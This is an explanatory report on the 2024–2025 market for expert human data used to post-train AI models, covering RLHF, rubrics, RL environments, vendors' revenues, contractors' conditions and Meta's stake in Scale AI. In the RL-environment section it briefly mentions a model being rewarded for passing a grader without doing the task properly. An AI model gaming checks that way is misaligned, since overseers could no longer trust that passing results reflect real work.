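# The market for expert human data in AI post-training, 2024 to 2025

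## What do AI labs buy from human experts, and why were crowdworkers no longer enough?

In the market for expert human data, AI companies pay doctors, lawyers, programmers, scientists and other specialists to write or judge material for training AI models. The main buyers are frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They usually buy through data vendors, which recruit people, set them tasks and sell the results. Labs had paid for human-made data long before 2024, but much of it came from crowdworkers, who do short labelling tasks that require no specialist training. In 2024 and 2025, much of the spending shifted to domain experts, people with professional or academic knowledge of the task's subject.

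Most of this work is used in post-training. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. It can then continue a document convincingly, but it often fails to do what a user asks. Post-training trains it to follow instructions, reason and carry out tasks.

### How human judgments get into a model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the classic procedure, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The model first learns by imitation. A person reads a prompt and writes the answer a good assistant would give, called a demonstration, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar text.

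Next come preference comparisons, in which a person judges which of two AI answers is better. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which is efficient, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. A second model, the reward model, learns from these pairs to give any answer a single score r. The rule that ties scores to choices is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

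The function σ converts the difference between two answers' scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Each comparison then adjusts the reward model's scores. If the model scores A one point above B and the labeller picks A, training widens the gap slightly. If the labeller picks B, training pushes the other way almost three times as hard, because the model gave that choice a lower probability. Over many comparisons, the gap settles near the log odds that labellers prefer one answer to the other, but the data doesn't include their reasons.

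Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the last step. The model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that learned from demonstrations. Because nobody needs to read these new answers, a few thousand hours of human judgment can guide a very large amount of training, and mistakes in that judgment can misdirect it.

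For a long time, the judgments needed little expertise. Scale AI, later one of the largest vendors, started with contractors in countries such as India, Venezuela and the Philippines, who labelled images or answered simple questions for pennies per task, according to *How Meta’s $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025). The work for InstructGPT was only slightly more demanding. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, and used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations and 33,000 for comparisons. It screened contractors for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and the ability to recognise harmful text, but not for medical or legal knowledge. That suited the prompts, nearly half of which asked the model to generate text. The approach worked well enough that labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter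 InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

Meta followed a similar path at a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations, partly because the model's own answers were often as good as the ones people wrote. Meta then shifted its effort to comparisons and collected 1,418,091 of them. It collected them in weekly batches because a reward model becomes less accurate when the answers it scores no longer resemble the ones it was trained on. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of collecting comparisons, with longer prompts than before and a new step in which annotators edited the better answer to improve it further.

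Meta stopped collecting demonstrations for Llama 2, an early sign that crowdworkers would not be enough. Once a model writes as well as the average labeller, it learns little from copying their work. Having labellers compare answers instead delayed the problem, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write, but they still need some grasp of the subject to do so.

### More votes cannot replace knowledge

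Preference data is noisy. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many datasets and names tiredness and lack of expertise among the causes. It also points out that a preference often has no true label, since two careful people can want different things from an answer. In medicine or tax law, though, much of the disagreement is about facts.

The usual way to reduce noise is to ask several labellers and take the majority answer, which improves accuracy when each labeller is more likely to be right than wrong and reduces it when each is more likely to be wrong. In a hypothetical example, nine labellers judge whether an answer about a drug is correct. If each is right 60% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right about 73% of the time. With ninety-nine labellers, that rises to about 98%. If a misconception common among laypeople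 lowers each labeller's accuracy to 45%, the majority is right only about 38% of the time with nine labellers and about 16% with ninety-nine.

Under the formula above, RLHF favours whichever answer most labellers choose, as a vote count would. If they choose the correct answer 60% of the time, its score settles about 0.4 points above the wrong one's. If they choose it 45% of the time, its score settles 0.2 points below, and reinforcement learning then trains the model towards the mistake. Buying more comparisons from the same people makes the estimate of that gap more precise but doesn't reverse it.

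GPQA gives some idea of how common such questions are. David Rein and colleagues built this test from 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, all written by specialists, and compared two groups of people on it. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists who held or were pursuing a PhD in the field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in hindsight, while highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing would have got them 25%. On a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond, both specialists were right and most of the outsiders were wrong, so a majority vote among the outsiders could not have found the answer.

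GPQA selected questions to produce this gap between specialists and outsiders, so it doesn't show how often ordinary chatbot users ask such questions. It also tests answering, which may be harder than judging two finished answers. Even the specialists scored only 65%, so a credential doesn't guarantee a correct label. Still, the outsiders were clever and had time to search for answers, which is more than most labelling jobs allow. Effort and a search engine seem to make up for little of the knowledge that non-specialists lack.

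### Reasoning models and the search for a grader

Demand shifted further in late 2024, with models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the September 2024 announcement of its first such model, o1, reported an average of 74% on a hard American school mathematics exam, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI also recruited people with PhDs to take the GPQA Diamond test so that it could compare the model's performance with theirs.

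*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes how this training works. A model attempts the same question several times, sometimes hundreds of times. A check scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. For mathematics, the check can compare the final answer with a known one, and for code, it can run the program against tests. Automatic checks like these supply a verifiable reward without anyone having to judge the answer.

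A letter advising a client on a merger has no test suite that software can run to check it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls this a verification gap: the new method worked where software could establish correctness but did not extend to open-ended tasks. Before a machine can reward a good answer, someone has to define one, and in medicine, law or finance that person has to know the field. According to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a Chinese-language report by 科技迷M (2026) drawing on interviews with more than thirty workers, AI companies set out to create the missing tests and have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what doing a job well means.

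Mathematics and code also needed experts, but for a different reason. If a model fails a problem on every attempt, or solves it every time, there is no difference between attempts to learn from. Useful problems therefore fall within a narrow range of difficulty, which rises as models improve. Patel and AJ give the example of Alibaba's Qwen, which used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one stage of training, each as hard as possible while still within the model's reach. Few crowdworkers could write such questions, and Patel and AJ report that labs recruit science and engineering PhDs to do it.

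According to Perrigo, reasoning models led OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to seek predominantly expert data, and the most lucrative kind came from PhDs who wrote down each step of their solutions. The people he quotes on the shift run data vendors, which profit when labs believe in it, and labs keep their exact requests secret. But the shift is consistent with the technical record, including Meta's longer prompts and the narrow range of useful problems.

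By 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. A chemist can now teach such a model little by answering questions of that type. This helps explain why so much expert work consists of finding what models still get wrong and specifying what a right answer would contain.

### One medical question, five products

In a hypothetical case, a 68-year-old woman takes warfarin, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat. She asks a chatbot whether she can also take trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic that a clinic prescribed for her bladder infection. The antibiotic can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause serious bleeding. A physician knows about this risk, but nothing in the woman's question indicates it.

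A vendor could ask the physician for a **demonstration**, in which she writes the whole reply, covering the risk, the advice to call the prescriber before the first dose, and the signs of bleeding that need urgent care. For some projects, she would also write out her reasoning. Workers told 科技迷M that they wrote each step in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself.

For a **preference comparison**, the physician reads two model answers. Answer A is warm and fluent, says the antibiotic is fine, and adds that patients on warfarin should always watch for unusual bleeding. Answer B is curt but warns of the interaction and sends the woman to her prescriber. It also tells her to stop warfarin until she has finished the antibiotic, which could put her at risk of a stroke. The physician picks B as the less dangerous answer, though a layperson might well pick A. Even the physician's choice trains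 the reward model only to score B above A, and doesn't mark the instruction to stop warfarin as dangerous.

A **problem with a checkable answer** removes the ambiguity. The physician rewrites the case as a multiple-choice question about which of four antibiotics is most likely to strengthen warfarin's effect, and a program compares the letter the model chooses with hers. The check is inexpensive and reliable, but a model that passes it can still fail to mention the interaction to a patient who doesn't ask about it.

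With a **rubric**, the physician lists weighted criteria for the original question, and a grader marks each one as met or not.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the antibiotic can strengthen warfarin and cause bleeding | +10 | no | yes |
| Tells her to contact the prescriber or a pharmacist before the first dose | +7 | no | yes |
| Names bleeding as a sign to watch for | +3 | yes | no |
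| Tells her to stop warfarin on her own | −8 | no | yes |

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a set of law and finance tasks from Scale AI, uses a scoring formula that fits this case. It adds the weights of all criteria the answer meets and divides by the sum of the positive weights, here 20. Answer A gets 3/20, or 0.15. Answer B gets (10 + 7 − 8)/20, or 0.45, and without the dangerous sentence it would get 0.85. So the rubric ranks the answers as the physician did and also shows where B went wrong.

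Scores also depend on how a rubric handles negative criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) phrases pitfalls positively ("avoids telling her to stop warfarin") and divides by the sum of all the weights. That would give A 11/28, or 0.39, and B 17/28, or 0.61. B still scores higher, but the gap is smaller. The paper also notes that a verifiable reward is the special case of a rubric whose only criterion is whether the answer matches the key.

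The grader is usually another AI model, so the physician writes the rubric once and software can apply it to thousands of attempts. This only works if each criterion contains everything the grader needs, so "mentions the interaction" is not enough. Akyürek and colleagues tested whether a model could do the grading on 101 tasks. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.61 against 0.59. Agreement was decent in both cases, but far from perfect.

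The fifth product is a task in an **RL environment**, a simulated workplace in which a model learns by trial and error. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at labs and start-ups for the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, describe copies of spreadsheets, shopping sites and financial terminals. A medical version could be a mock clinic with patient records, a drug database and a messaging system. After receiving the woman's request, the model should find warfarin in her record, hold the antibiotic order, message the prescriber with an alternative and leave the warfarin dose unchanged. A grader then checks the clinic's records. Engineers build the software, and the physician supplies the case, the traps in the record and the definition of success. The grader has to be hard to cheat, because training will also reward a model that finds a way to pass without doing the task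 properly.

Labs buy demonstrations mainly for training, but they use the other four products for both training and evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues trained on comparisons and then measured the result with new ones. Tests like GPQA consist of checkable problems, and problems of the same form provide verifiable rewards for training. Labs use environments mostly for reinforcement learning. An employee of one start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for this purpose outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one. Successful runs in these environments can also become new demonstrations, which no human has to write.

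Rubrics became publicly prominent as a way to test models. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for OpenAI's HealthBench, which covers 5,000 health conversations, most of them synthetic. PRBench has 19,356 criteria from 182 professionals, and *ProfBench* (2025) applies rubrics to chemistry, physics, consulting and finance. A benchmark with an automatic grader can also be used to train models. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. Labs have to keep training and test questions separate, because a high score on questions a model has trained on is weak evidence of its ability. Akyürek and colleagues hold back a private set of tasks to detect such contamination.

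## Who sold expert data, and how much did they earn?

Most of the companies that sold expert data in 2025 started in other businesses. Scale AI and Surge AI began in data labelling, in 2016 and 2020 respectively, but Mercor, Turing and micro1 started as recruiters, Handshake as a job site for students, and Invisible Technologies as an outsourcing firm. Once labs wanted specialists such as cardiologists rather than general workers, the hard part was finding them and checking their qualifications, which recruiters already knew how to do.

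According to Contrary Research, which profiles private technology companies, Mercor began when three 19-year-olds used WhatsApp and Google Sheets to match developers in India with American start-ups. Their first client paid $500 a week for a developer, of which they kept about 30%. By mid-2023 they had built an AI interviewer to screen applicants, and over the next two years AI labs became their main customers. Turing also shifted toward AI labs when OpenAI hired it to help train models to write code.

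Handshake already had experts when it opened its AI business in January 2025. Its recruiting business had almost stopped growing in 2024, but as Sacra's *Handshake Shifts to Credentialed Expert Network* points out, the company had ties to universities and a large pool of graduates whose academic identities it had verified.

Most of the figures in the table below come from Contrary Research. Mercor's 2025 revenue is based on financial documents that The Information described in July 2026, and its run rates are outside estimates from Sacra's *Mercor*. A blank cell means there is no reliable public figure.

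| Vendor | Origin | Source of experts | 2024 revenue | 2025 revenue | Latest valuation | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2016, data labelling | Its own contractor network | About $870M | | About $29B, implied by Meta's purchase, June 2025 | |
| Surge AI | 2020, data labelling | About one million annotators | $1B to $1.2B | | | |
| Mercor | 2023, recruiting engineers | Applicants screened by an AI interviewer | About $10M gross | About $360M gross; run rate about $760M at year end | $20B, November 2026 | $614M gross in the first half; run rate about $3B in October |
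| Turing | 2018, recruiting developers | Over three million developers | Run rate about $300M, undated | | $2.2B, March 2025 | |
| Handshake | 2014, student job site | 18 million students and alumni | About $190M, before its AI business | Run rate about $280M in August, some $80M of it from AI | $3.5B, January 2022 | Gross run rate from AI nearly $1B in April |
| micro1 | 2022, AI recruiter | Applicants screened by an AI interviewer | Run rate about $7M at year end | Run rate $100M in December | $500M, September 2025 | |
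| Invisible | 2015, outsourcing | A global workforce it recruits and trains | $134M | | About $2B, September 2025 | |

### Why the figures do not compare directly

Mercor's 2025 earnings can reasonably be measured in three ways. Customers paid it about $360 million over the year. Its run rate, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, had reached about $760 million by December. Its gross margin was about 27%, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. That margin leaves roughly $97 million of the year's revenue after the experts' pay and other direct costs. Mercor ended 2025 nearly as large as Scale had been in 2024 when measured by run rate, but less than half the size by annual revenue.

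Hornstein and Weinberg reported in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* in April 2026 that Handshake's gross run rate from AI training had risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion. Sacra estimates that Handshake keeps about $300 million of that after paying its contractors.

Scale's revenue figure of $870 million for 2024 looks solid. The Information reported sales of almost $400 million in the first half, nearly four times the figure a year earlier, so Scale needed only modest growth in the second half to reach that total. Sacra's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* (2026) gives a higher estimate of $1.5 billion, but that is an annualised rate. To take in $1.5 billion during 2024, Scale would have needed sales of $1.1 billion in the second half, almost three times those in the first.

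Surge was probably larger than Scale. Reports put its 2024 revenue at $1 billion to $1.2 billion, and The Information described it in 2025 as having overtaken Scale without outside investment. Its valuation is much less certain. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) states that Surge was valued at $25 billion in 2025. Surge held funding talks that year, but Contrary Research still described it as bootstrapped in early 2026, so the $25 billion may be a price that was discussed but that no investor paid.

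### Mercor's arithmetic in October 2025

In October 2025 Mercor raised $350 million at a valuation of $10 billion, five times its valuation in February. Mercor said at the time that it had about 30,000 contractors and paid them an average of $85 an hour, or more than $1.5 million a day in total.

At $85 an hour, $1.5 million a day buys about 17,600 hours of work, or roughly 123,500 hours a week. That averages about four hours a week for each contractor. Few people could live on that, so most contractors may have had other jobs, or a minority may have worked long weeks while many others waited for tasks. Both groups appear in workers' accounts.

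The payouts are harder to reconcile with the revenue. At $1.5 million a day, Mercor would pay contractors about $550 million a year, yet its reported revenue run rate was only $450 million to $500 million. AllMind AI notes that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, includes everything customers pay in that figure, before contractors get their share. It also reports that Mercor made a $6 million profit in the first half of 2025, which would have been impossible if the company had paid out more than it took in.

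Timing probably explains most of the gap. If the gross margin was 27% and contractors' pay made up all the direct costs, payouts were 73% of revenue:

$550 million ÷ 0.73 ≈ $750 million.

That is close to the year-end run rate of $760 million. A run rate of $450 million would support payouts of only about $0.9 million a day. AllMind AI gives the $450 million figure for the period when Mercor was still negotiating the round, so it was probably out of date by the time Mercor announced its daily payouts.

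The match is only limited evidence, because 27% is an average for the whole year and Mercor has direct costs besides contractors. In *Mercor*, selinasstack assumes that the company keeps 35% and arrives at about $840 million. Sacra's estimate that contractors receive 60% to 70% of revenue gives $780 million to $910 million. These figures are all far above $450 million, so the conclusion that the reported run rate lagged behind holds for all of these margins.

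Mercor's actual annual total of about $360 million is also roughly consistent with its run rate, which was about $35 million at the end of 2024, $75 million in February, $100 million in March, $450 million around October and $760 million in December. Linear interpolation between those points gives about $310 million for the year. Growth somewhat earlier than the interpolation assumes could explain the difference.

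### Faster growth, few customers

Mercor's gross revenue for 2025 must have been about $361 million. The Information reported gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, "up 70% from all of last year". 茄子's summary calls the same 70% year-on-year growth, which would normally mean that Mercor made the $361 million in the first half of 2025 alone. That can't be right, because it implies an average annual run rate of $722 million for those six months, and Mercor had reported a run rate of $100 million in March 2025.

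Mercor said its run rate had reached $2 billion by June 2026, as Lazarus reported in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (2026). Sacra puts the run rate at $3 billion by the end of October, above the $2.8 billion that Mercor had told investors to expect at year end.

Daily payouts rose at a similar pace. They were above $2 million in May, according to a post on Mercor's own site, *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026), and above $4 million by August, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Both put the number of contractors at about 30,000, the same as in October 2025. If average pay was still $85 an hour, $4 million a day would cover about eleven hours of work a week per contractor. Mercor seems to have grown by giving each contractor more work or paying more for it, unless the 30,000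 is an old figure that sources keep repeating.

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Mercor told potential investors that its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Information warned that one of these companies might switch to a rival, and Meta had already paused its work with Mercor that spring after a data breach. Mercor is responding by selling to other businesses. According to 茄子, Mercor, which was raising money, forecast that model makers would supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, and that its gross margin would rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56%.

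Investors doubled Mercor's valuation to $20 billion in 2026. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported only talks. On 10 November, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced a $750 million round at that valuation. Part of the round was a tender, in which investors buy shares from employees and the money doesn't go to the company. Mercor hasn't said how large that part was (Riley, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, 2026). At a run rate of $3 billion and a margin of 33%, Mercor would keep about $1 billion a year before its other costs, so investors valued the company at about twenty times that amount.

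### What the labs spent

The labs don't publish what they spend on human data. Garrett Lord, Handshake's chief executive, estimates that each leading lab spends about $1 billion a year. Lord sells to these labs and benefits if investors and experts believe the market is enormous. His 2025 interview with Lenny's Newsletter, *Inside the expert network training every frontier AI model*, was billed as explaining why labs have "unlimited demand for human expertise".

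His figure for 2024 looks too high. Scale, Surge, Turing, Invisible and Mercor together took in about $2.3 billion to $2.5 billion, if Turing's run rate approximates its annual revenue. Even if five labs had paid all of it, each would have spent about half a billion dollars on average, and some of the money came from other customers. Labs also pay smaller vendors and their own staff, which would raise their total spending. His estimate for 2025 is easier to believe, since Mercor, Handshake and micro1 were all growing quickly, but there are no good annual totals for Scale or Surge to check it against.

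### What a project is like for the expert

*你可能會是下個目標* ("You could be next"), a repost of a 2026 feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, profiles several workers. One of them, whom it calls Katya, had lost much of her content marketing work to AI. She answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour, and an AI interviewer called Melvin interviewed her on camera, asking specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a contract. She had to pass a background check and install monitoring software.

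Katya joined a Slack channel where hundreds of people were writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Each task took several hours and then went to other workers for review. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client". She enjoyed the work, and the pay was good. Mercor paused the project two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening and gave her 45 minutes' notice of the onboarding call.

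*I Work in Hollywood* describes a similar experience. The writer's project was supposed to last two months at 20 hours a week. She got about 10 hours a week for two weeks, with constant interruptions, before the project ended one morning without notice.

Work stops and starts because of how labs buy data. A lab finds that its model is weak in chemistry and asks a vendor for chemists. They produce a batch of data, then the work pauses while the lab tests how the data affected the model. The lab may then want something slightly different, or only organic chemists, or nothing more. If the new tasks take longer than budgeted, the vendor cuts pay or shortens the time allowed. Vendors often get little warning of these changes, and they can't easily refuse the labs' terms because about half a dozen labs buy most of this data in bulk. They therefore keep a surplus of screened people on call. Foody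 says Mercor's network has more than five million experts, well over a hundred for every one who works in a given week.

The monitoring software, Insightful, recorded one television writer's working time to the second, and Mercor could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive. Worried about missing his targets, the writer switched the software off and worked unpaid. A retail specialist's time limit for a task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for help, which vendors forbid because they are selling human expertise. Companies say they need the software to record hours accurately and catch this kind of cheating.

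Secrecy also weakens the experts' bargaining position. A Mercor agreement allowed workers to describe their work only in general terms, such as providing expertise to improve a top lab's models. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, argues in the same feature that such restrictions keep pay down because workers can't ask to be paid for experience they can't show.

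### Pay and the dispute over contractor status

Advertised rates can be very high. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that Mercor, Surge, Scale and Turing paid some professionals hundreds of dollars an hour, and Advisor Perspectives found a few at $1,000. According to Sacra, Handshake paid $100 to $125 for specialised work in mathematics, physics and computer science. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports that platforms were still recruiting professionals at $100 or more in November 2026.

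AI Productivity reports pay of $16 to $250 an hour at Mercor. The work at the bottom of that range had little to do with expertise. In autumn 2025, about 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor at $21 an hour. In November, Mercor ended the project and invited them to a new one, which workers found to be the same job at $16. Mercor said the new project offered "steadier task volumes" and allowed more hours a week.

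Hourly rates also don't reflect the time people spent waiting for work. Katya applied for dozens of projects and got three. A playwright made $10,000 a month. A linguist had steady rubric work for a year, then went five months without any after models became so good that he could no longer write questions they failed.

California and some other states had minimum wages above the project's rate of $16 an hour. Mercor treats its workers as independent contractors, who, unlike employees, have no right to a minimum wage, overtime, paid leave or unemployment benefits. One supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively recruit in those states, but that people there who were already on the project could continue at $16.

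Workers filed three class actions against Mercor in the six months before the feature appeared, arguing that its "extraordinary control" over them made them employees. Surge and Scale faced similar suits, and Scale was settling. Strict time limits and monitoring support the workers' case, although their freedom to turn down projects weakens it. Mercor says contractors choose when and how much to work. Its spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said projects can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and attributed many of the complaints to people expecting a full-time job.

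## What did Meta's investment in Scale AI change?

On 12 June 2025, Meta announced that it was investing $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake. That price implies a value for the whole company of

$14.3 billion ÷ 0.49 ≈ $29.2 billion,

which was more than double Scale's valuation a year earlier and over thirty times its 2024 revenue. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on "superintelligence" at Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board, as O'Brien (2025), in *Meta ramps up AI efforts*, reported. Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive. Meta's shares carry no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025).

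The Information's *Meta to Pay Nearly $15 Billion for Scale AI Stake* reported that the cash from Meta's $14.3 billion investment would go to Scale's existing shareholders, including venture capital firms and employees, rather than to the company itself.

### What was Meta buying?

The most obvious change was that Wang joined Meta. Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed in April, and Mark Zuckerberg was personally recruiting about 50 people for a new lab, according to Capital Brief. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* suggests that Wang and his team could help meet Meta's need for top talent. But Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that Wang took only roughly ten Scale employees with him, so if Meta wanted only people, it paid well over $1 billion for each. A month after Meta's deal, Google spent about $2.4 billion to hire the chief executive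 and senior researchers of the coding start-up Windsurf and license some of its technology.

Meta also wanted data. Semafor described the investment as partly an advance payment for data collection. A headline from the investor service TheFly put Meta's payments to Scale at $450 million or more a year for five years. The minimum total is $2.25 billion, less than a sixth of the price of the stake. Meta had been buying from Scale since 2019 and could have signed a larger supply contract without buying a stake, so data probably explains only part of the price.

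Meta may have limited its stake to 49% to avoid a merger review. According to heise online's *After Meta entry*, this gave Meta access to Scale's expertise while avoiding competition-law requirements, and The Standard's *Meta to pay nearly US$15 billion for Scale AI stake* relays a similar suggestion from The Information. Microsoft and Google had already hired the leaders of the chatbot companies Inflection AI and Character.AI without buying either company. Avoiding a review would explain why Meta didn't buy all of Scale, but not why it invested at all. Axios noted that regulators could still object to a minority stake.

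Scale's finance chief, Dennis Cinelli, said in CNBC's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025) that people "mischaracterize" the deal as an acquihire, a purchase made to obtain staff, in this case Wang. He is right that Scale kept operating and selling, but the price is hard to explain unless Meta valued Wang very highly.

### Why the other labs worried

A data vendor learns a lot about the models it helps to train. Customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products to work on, according to a Reuters report that Ada Derana republished as *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). If a lab orders 2,000 problems in protein chemistry and sends an unreleased model's failed answers as examples, anyone who sees the order can estimate how good the model is and what the lab is trying to improve. If the lab then orders ten times as many,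 the first batch probably helped. A competitor who saw these orders could learn which data to buy without paying for the failed experiments.

In an interview with Perrigo, Handshake's Garrett Lord compared this to carmakers letting competitors into their factories to watch how they work. Meta had more reason than most to want such information because it was behind.

Droege said in July that Meta had no preferential access to anything, according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). Meta's shares support his claim to a degree, because they are non-voting and Meta can't use them to order Scale to hand over a customer's files. But Wang was now both a director of Scale and a senior executive at Meta, one of the main rivals of Scale's customers. Directors normally see a company's plans and results, even if they never see an individual prompt. The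 labs were reportedly concerned that secrets could leak, but the reports don't describe any actual leak to Meta.

### Did the deal drive customers away?

The evidence is strongest for Google, Scale's largest customer. Google paid Scale about $150 million in 2024, or 17% of Scale's $870 million in revenue, and planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. In the week of the deal, Google talked to several of Scale's rivals and sought to move all its key contracts away from Scale. It had been spreading its work among more vendors for over a year, so Scale might have lost some of it anyway, but the plan to spend a third more in 2025 suggests that Google wasn't preparing to leave before the deal. The $200 million figure came from a single source, whereas five people told Reuters about the planned split from Scale. Google declined to comment, but its spokesperson pointed Perrigo to the Reuters report.

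OpenAI had started to leave Scale before Meta's investment. Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* that a spokesperson confirmed the phase-out the following week. The spokesperson said that Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and that OpenAI had concluded over the previous six to twelve months that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide. Reuters and Forbes had both reported a months-long pullback before OpenAI confirmed it, so OpenAI didn't invent this explanation after the deal. The explanation also fits the turn to reasoning models, which increased the demand for specialists. Scale had been recruiting people with doctorates and nursing degrees, but OpenAI increasingly used newer vendors such as Mercor.

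Still, the deal may have led OpenAI to end its work with Scale completely instead of only reducing it. Just after the announcement, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company would keep working with Scale. *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025) reported this on 16 June, three days before Metz reported the opposite. Friar may have been speaking diplomatically, or OpenAI may have changed its plans.

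There is less evidence about Scale's other customers. Reuters reported that Microsoft was also backing away from Scale, and a single source told the news agency that Elon Musk's xAI wanted to leave.

Scale's rivals described a rush of new business. Lord said demand for Handshake's services had "tripled overnight". Jonathan Siddharth, Turing's chief executive, said his company had added potential contracts worth $50 million in two weeks, and the head of Labelbox expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year. All three were advertising to customers they hoped to win. Handshake's AI business was about five months old, so demand may have tripled from a low base. The two weeks Turing cited began before news of the deal came out.

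A Scale spokesperson told Perrigo that smaller competitors were driving much of the confusion by "promoting false claims", and that Scale's commitment to protecting customer data had not changed. This is a fair reason to be cautious about the sales figures, but it doesn't rebut the reporting on Google. The deal very probably caused Google to leave, and it probably sped up or completed OpenAI's departure, which was already under way.

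### Cuts, complaints and a lawsuit

In July, Scale laid off 200 employees, about 14% of its workforce, and stopped working with 500 of its thousands of contractors. Droege told staff that the data business had hired too many people too quickly over the past year, which had led to "too many layers, excessive bureaucracy", according to Bloomberg, as relayed by OODA Loop. By his account, the problem predated Meta's investment. But Scale also needed fewer people because it had just lost its largest customer, and Droege had good reason not to emphasise that.

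Current and former contractors also noticed a change, and complained to Business Insider of pay cuts, long unpaid onboarding and less work. Its article, *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, is based on interviews with only five of them, along with internal correspondence.

In August, TechCrunch reported that researchers at Meta considered Scale's data low quality and preferred to work with Surge and Mercor. A Meta spokesperson disputed that there were quality problems. casilli.fr's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* (2025), a critical essay on Scale, treats the report as proof that Meta had bought a company that couldn't deliver. The essay also cites an investigation by Africa Uncensored, which found that Scale had recruited thousands of highly qualified "AI tutors" and left them idle for months while people on minimal wages did the work. A vendor that gives specialist work to non-specialists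 would produce the kind of data OpenAI complained about. The idle experts don't prove deception, though, since vendors routinely keep more people on call than they need.

Meta bought from Scale's rivals even though it owned 49% of Scale. The 5,000 people who tagged Instagram videos through Mercor that autumn were working for Meta, but this was low-skilled work, so it isn't evidence of whose expert data was better.

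In September, Scale sued Mercor and a former Scale employee who had joined it. Scale alleged that he had taken confidential documents and, while still working there, tried to win one of Scale's largest customers for Mercor. Mercor said it had no interest in Scale's trade secrets. The alleged secrets concerned customers and sales strategy, which suggests how valuable a single large account had become.

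### How Scale could lose Google and still grow

"We've grown every single month since the deal happened," Droege said in September, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege*. In November, Cinelli said the same of the data business and said that Scale had $1 billion on its balance sheet. He also said that Scale still worked with all the major AI labs, although its website listed Meta as a customer but not OpenAI, Google or xAI.

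The full-year results partly support the two executives. Scale told Forbes that its 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion, at most 15% more than in 2024. In its review of the year, Scale AI (2026) reported that its data business had performed best in the second half and had become profitable. The review also mentions over $1 billion in "new business", which refers to contracts rather than revenue.

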